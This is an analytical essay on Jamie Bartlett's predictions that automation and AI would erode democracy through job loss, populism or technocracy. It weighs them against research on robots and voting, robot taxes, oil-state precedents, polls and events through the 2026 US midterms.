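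Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi showed in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But Stokes studied the gradual erosion of democracy and found that wealth protects only weakly against it and that a democracy's age makes no meaningful difference. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article about the research for an American teachers' union, describes the United States as similar to other eroding democracies. This supports Bartlett's concern about mature Western countries. Stokes also found that social media had little effect, which is a problem for much of the rest of Bartlett's book.

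The evidence has limits. Inequality raises the risk of erosion, but many unequal democracies will survive. Costa Rica is more unequal than the United States and has been a democracy since 1949. Rau and Stokes think it unlikely that erosion causes the inequality, but a third factor, such as weak courts, might contribute to both. The hundred models are also not independent tests, because they all draw on the same few decades of history. A national measure of inequality does not show how many people are in the middle, or whether automation is the reason the others are not.

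It is also unclear how inequality does the harm. Bartlett emphasises rich people buying influence. In an essay for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Stokes describes citizens who were left behind by economic change and came to believe that the established parties did not care about them. Limits on political donations might reduce the influence of the rich, but would do little to win back those voters.

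### Taxing robots and sharing the gains

Bartlett's remedies include taxing robots, spreading the wealth technology companies generate, and introducing a "Universal Training Income". Publishers Weekly's *The People Vs. Democracy* listed robot taxes among the book's common-sense solutions, but Beer thought nobody could enforce them.

Bill Gates made the idea of a robot tax famous in 2017. He said that a factory worker who earns $50,000 pays tax on it, so a government should tax a robot that does the same work at a similar level. The economist Lawrence Summers replied that it made little sense to single out robots when airport kiosks and word processors also save labour. Deciding what to tax is harder with AI, because a tax inspector can count robot arms but cannot easily tell how many clerks a chatbot has replaced.

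Summers mainly objected that machines make a country richer, so taxing them leaves less to share. On this view, a government should let companies produce goods as cheaply as they can, then tax the resulting incomes and help the people who lost out.

One reply is that tax systems already favour machines. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo calculated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American taxes on labour were 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, while those on equipment and software were about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. A company might therefore buy a machine that does the job no better than a person because the machine is taxed less. Governments could remove that advantage without having to define what counts as a robot.

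The research on rents also suggests that a tax discouraging some automation would cost the country much less than Summers feared. Choosing machines to avoid paying high wages offset 60 to 90 per cent of automation's productivity gains between 1980 and 2016, according to MIT Economics' *Study*. In the earlier example, a tax of $6 an hour on the $25 machine would keep the worker in the $30 job and prevent the $5 loss. But the same tax could also block a $17 machine from replacing a worker who earns $20 and could earn the same elsewhere, which would waste $3 an hour. A tax office cannot tell the two cases apart, so a robot tax would have to be low, or aimed at particular industries.

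A robot tax might also be temporary. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a tax makes sense while people who trained for routine jobs are still working, and should end when they retire. Younger people can choose another occupation, which Bartlett's truck driver, at 50, mostly cannot do.

Governments that tax high incomes and wealth directly don't have to decide what counts as a robot. A researcher on wealth and democracy told the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research centre in New York, that governments should limit both the concentration of wealth and its influence on politics. The researcher cited Massachusetts, which raised nearly $3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year from a tax on incomes above a million dollars without driving millionaires away. Such a tax would apply to the owners of AI companies as well as people who became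 rich in other ways.

Bartlett is less sure how to hand the money out. His training income seems inconsistent with his scorn for the idea of turning truckers into programmers, although a driver might well retrain for something closer to his old job. He also doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would satisfy people who had lost their work. Sam Altman had defended the idea in the BBC film, and Bartlett told McCormack that Altman would not be happy living on government money himself. The payments would also be too small to replace lost wages. Andrew Yang, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, was proposing $1,000 a month, which McCormack compared with a truck driver's pay of $72,000 a year, a gap of $60,000 a year.

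## From job loss to authoritarian rule: strongmen or technocrats

Bartlett expected people who lost their livelihoods to machines to be angry. But in the book's introduction and his main articles and interviews of 2017 and 2018, he did not directly argue that they would put a strongman in power. He came closest in a June 2017 Guardian article, reposted by Artepolitica, where he wrote that Donald Trump had correctly pointed to middle America's stagnating wages, which Bartlett attributed partly to technological change. He called right-wing populism "in part at least, a reaction to changes digital technology has already wrought". He thought disappointed voters might become even more radical if wages stayed flat and the promised jobs did not return.

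Bartlett expected the rise of the right to be short-lived. He called it "an early skirmish" in a longer upheaval and thought technology would soon overwhelm the populists, along with every other movement that failed to understand it. Trump might slow immigration for a while, he wrote, "but who will stop the robots and the smiling data scientist?"

He underestimated how easily populists could take up the subject. In December 2024, after winning a second term, Trump sided with American dockworkers who wanted to keep automated machinery out of their ports. Their union soon won a contract that restricts such machinery.

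Bartlett thought the 1820s a better comparison than the 1930s, because the turmoil of industrialisation did not push Britain "into the arms of tyrants". His dates are loose, since the Luddite attacks and the murder of a prime minister that he includes in the period both happened in the 1810s. The comparison is also less comforting than he makes it sound. Britain avoided a dictator, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent troops against the Luddites, and most of the workers who lost out could not vote.

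### Populism and social media

When Bartlett explained populism at any length, he mostly wrote about the internet. According to Seidler's summary of the book, people share emotional and sometimes false content so fast that populist, autocratic leaders can offer to relieve the worries it causes. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The People Vs Tech Quotes*, Bartlett describes "re-tribalisation", in which small, like-minded groups replace loyalty to a broad party because anyone with a grievance can now find thousands of people who share it. In his experience, this was worse among educated people than among the ignorant or the poor, because educated people trusted their own reasoning too much.

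In *The real radicals are now on the right*, Bartlett accepted that economics, xenophobia and unease about rapid change explained some of the populist right's success, but he thought analysts had missed the attraction of belonging to a rebellious counter-culture. He kept to this kind of explanation in Intelligence Squared's *Trump podcasters and the new age of confusion with Jamie Bartlett*, where he described an online information system that perfectly suits politicians like Trump.

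The interviewer in WhoWhatWhy's *The Internet Is Killing Democracy* (2018) asked Bartlett what connected technology with the rise of authoritarian regimes. In his answer, Bartlett talked about surveillance and did not mention jobs. He also feared that people in struggling democracies would look at China's apparent stability, want the same, and drift into "some kind of horrible techno-authoritarianism".

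One reviewer, John Fanning, connected the two in *Reclaiming Democracy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018). He wrote that a hollowed-out middle class leaves a shrinking tax base, a smaller welfare state and disgruntled voters, and that targeted messages on social media then make those voters more likely to fall for "political strongmen". This is part of his summary of Bartlett's book, though Fanning may have added the last step himself. The combined argument is better than either half alone, because lost income explains why people are angry and social media helps explain whom they turn to.

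### Revolt and sabotage

Antonio García Martínez, the former Facebook executive in the BBC film, thought people who lost their jobs might turn to violence rather than elections. According to IBTimes UK, he said the United States had 300 million guns, mostly in the hands of people "who are getting economically displaced", and that "there could be a revolt". His claim about who owns the guns is doubtful, because American surveys have generally found guns at least as common in better-off households as in poor ones.

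Bartlett shared the worry, but wrote, "Survivalism seems like overkill to me," in a Mashable article that The Lowdown Blog (2017) reposted in part. He thought some of the fear about robots was overdone, though he expected at least economic and social turbulence. In the same article, García Martínez predicted a gradual dislocation of the economy, with unrest growing alongside it, which was a milder forecast than the one he gave on television.

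By March 2018 Bartlett had moved closer to him. In the article that Madan reposted, he predicted a "year of the neo-luddite", in which hostility to technology would turn into action. He did not believe drivers would quietly accept losing their jobs. He also said that when automation prevented Trump's promised jobs from appearing, people would blame the robots and "take it out on them, too". This is almost the opposite of the strongman prediction, because voters who blame machines have less reason to want a leader who blames foreigners.

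His examples do not fit displaced workers very well. The arsonists who attacked La Casemate, a technology workshop in Grenoble, in November 2017 complained of surveillance and capitalism in their statement. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign against modern technology, but he was a mathematician who had chosen to live off the grid. The taxi drivers who blocked roads in protest at Uber are a closer match, although they had lost business to other drivers, not machines.

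Bartlett opposed violence and thought machine-breakers would fail, as they had 200 years earlier. But he wanted "a little luddism", meaning a willingness to judge technology by its harms as well as its benefits. A few months earlier, in a Spectator article quoted in NEXT Conference's *Digital sucks* (2017), he had welcomed the backlash against technology companies but warned that it was becoming "a blind emotional rage against the machines".

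People have attacked machines since then, but seldom over jobs. A crowd in San Francisco burned a driverless Waymo taxi in February 2024, and rioters burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests about immigration raids. Organised workers have had more success, as the dockworkers' contract shows. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, sees the whole dispute as an old struggle for power. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses his account, in which bosses use new technology to deskill workers and make their position less secure. If he is right, workers have more to gain from bargaining with employers than from smashing machines.

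### How people vote where robots arrive

Political scientists and economists have tested the strongman version more directly than Bartlett did. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not tell from voters' current jobs alone whether robots had affected them. A man who would once have become a welder in a car factory may now drive a delivery van because robots do the welding.

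Anelli and his colleagues therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before robots arrived. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was installing robots to measure each person's exposure to automation. People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties. The result held after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, worry about status and the effects of globalisation.

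Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 47 per cent forecast, studied the United States with Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen. Their *Political Machinery* (2018) measured each local labour market's exposure to robots by the industries people worked in and how quickly those industries had adopted robots. Trump did better in the more exposed places in 2016, even after they allowed for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

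Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small influence could have changed the result, and many other small influences could have done the same. The comparison is also between places, so it cannot show whether the people who switched to Trump had lost work to robots themselves or had seen their neighbours lose it.

In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer followed the same people over time in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. He found that the populist right appealed particularly to routine workers who still had their jobs. Fear of slipping down the social ladder seemed to matter more than hardship. A bookkeeper who sees colleagues leave and nobody replace them may change her vote years before she loses her own job, if she ever does. So a slow decline in the middle of the job market could be enough for the strongman version, even without mass unemployment.

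But technology also creates contented voters. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), linked a long-running British survey to investment in computers and software by industry between 1997 and 2017. Workers with middling or high education generally gained as their industries digitised. They became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government. Studies that cover only the losers leave out this large group.

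It is also unclear whether people who lose out to automation know that a machine is responsible. Bartlett assumed that a stream of articles about robots would lead people to blame the robots. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation had affected jobs and would probably affect them in future. They believed her, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

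These studies cover only the turn to populism. Whether elected populists then override courts and parliaments depends on how strong those institutions are and whether other politicians defend them.

### AI as an election issue

The voting studies cover robots and older software, whereas language models mainly threaten office and professional work. People in those jobs tend to be educated and to live in cities, where radical-right parties usually do badly. They might move left, or demand limits on AI from the parties they already support. Kurer's finding about status could still apply to them, since a graduate who expected a professional career could end up with much lower status.

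The American midterm elections of November 2026 were an early, rough test. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, along with electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour stricter safety rules did well.

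A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so AI is not needed to explain the result. Still, the gains went to an established opposition party, not to a new strongman. In 2016 Trump could win votes from people angry at the government, but ten years later he was leading it, so the same anger could count against him.

Voters were clearer about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, and voters sided against the centres in nearly all of them. Opponents talked more about utility bills, water and air pollution than about work. This is close to the "little luddism" Bartlett had hoped for, with people voting against a technology they thought would harm them.

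### Government by machine

Bartlett (2018) gave his fullest account of the technocrat version in *How AI could kill off democracy*, four months after the book came out. He assumes that the technology works brilliantly. If software diagnoses illness better than doctors do, or gives a government good advice on where to send its police, ignoring it becomes hard to defend. As machines make more good decisions, human judgement starts to look slow and irrational. The result would be the shell democracy described in his book, run by a few "techno-wizards" whose systems nobody else could understand.

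He thought politicians would find this convenient, and expected "It was the algorithm" to become their favourite way of apologising without accepting blame. His example was the British health secretary Jeremy Hunt, who had told Parliament that 450,000 women had missed breast cancer screenings because a computer algorithm failed. An independent review later that year found that the problem came largely from confusion over the age at which screening should stop. This strengthens Bartlett's point, because Hunt had blamed a computer for what was largely human confusion.

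Most of this has nothing to do with employment, since a government could hand decisions to software while everyone kept their jobs. But Bartlett also makes an economic argument in the article, and it is his best link between the loss of middle-class work and authoritarian rule. He writes that for 200 years individual freedom helped the economy grow, and growth produced more well-off people who valued freedom. If growth came to depend on whoever owned the smart machines, a state could become rich without a free population, and its rulers would have less reason to tolerate freedom.

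Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove that need.

Oil offers a partial precedent. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that a government with oil money can tax its people lightly, and people who pay little tax demand less say in return. Other researchers dispute the finding. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it already had sound democratic institutions. The mature Western countries Bartlett writes about look more like Norway than a new oil state, which is a reason to think his mechanism would work slowly in them, if at all.

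On whether people would prefer such a system, Bartlett cited figures from the Journal of Democracy in which only 30 per cent of American millennials considered it essential to live in a democracy, against 72 per cent of people born in the 1930s. Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk, who published the figures, counted only respondents who chose 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, so an answer of 9 counted the same as an answer of 1. The gap between generations looks smaller when average scores are compared.

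Two other results from Foa and Mounk's *The Democratic Disconnect* (2016) are more relevant to Bartlett's two outcomes. Between 1995 and 2011, the share of Americans who liked the idea of a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections rose from 24 to 32 per cent. The share who wanted experts to make decisions instead of the government rose from 36 to 49 per cent. Rule by experts was more popular, as Bartlett would expect, but respondents may have been thinking of doctors and engineers rather than technology executives.

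Poll answers about AI itself vary with the question. In 2019, IE University in Spain asked Europeans whether they would rather have AI than politicians make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter said yes. Two years later it asked about giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm, and 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were against. Many of those in favour were probably expressing disgust with politicians, which is easy to do in a poll.

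Albania has tried something like it. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the job of keeping corruption out of public contracts. In December prosecutors accused the leaders of the state agency that had built Diella of rigging tenders, so the people running the system still needed oversight.

Emily Bell of Columbia Journalism School objected in her 2018 review of the book that protest was rising, which is hard to reconcile with a public that gives up its power contentedly. Bartlett partly agreed. "People tend to rebel and act when things get quite bad," he told Culture Trip that year, adding that recent months had made him more optimistic. The votes against data centres also support Bell, but they concerned visible buildings and rising bills, while Bartlett feared conveniences that nobody feels like resisting. One example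 was the voting app iSideWith, which nearly five million people in Britain had used to find out which party matched their views.

Technologists may also gain power with a populist's help. The Atlantic (2024) called Silicon Valley's ideology "authoritarian technocracy", almost Bartlett's phrase, but it described aggrieved, vindictive men rather than the progressive managers Bartlett had in mind. The following January, Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency under Elon Musk. Its staff cancelled contracts and pushed out civil servants across the American government. ProPublica reported that one of its engineers had used AI to pick out contracts for cancellation at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Musk got his authority from an elected president and lost it on leaving the government in May. By then far more Americans disliked Musk than liked him, whereas Bartlett had predicted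 that the technocrat would be popular.
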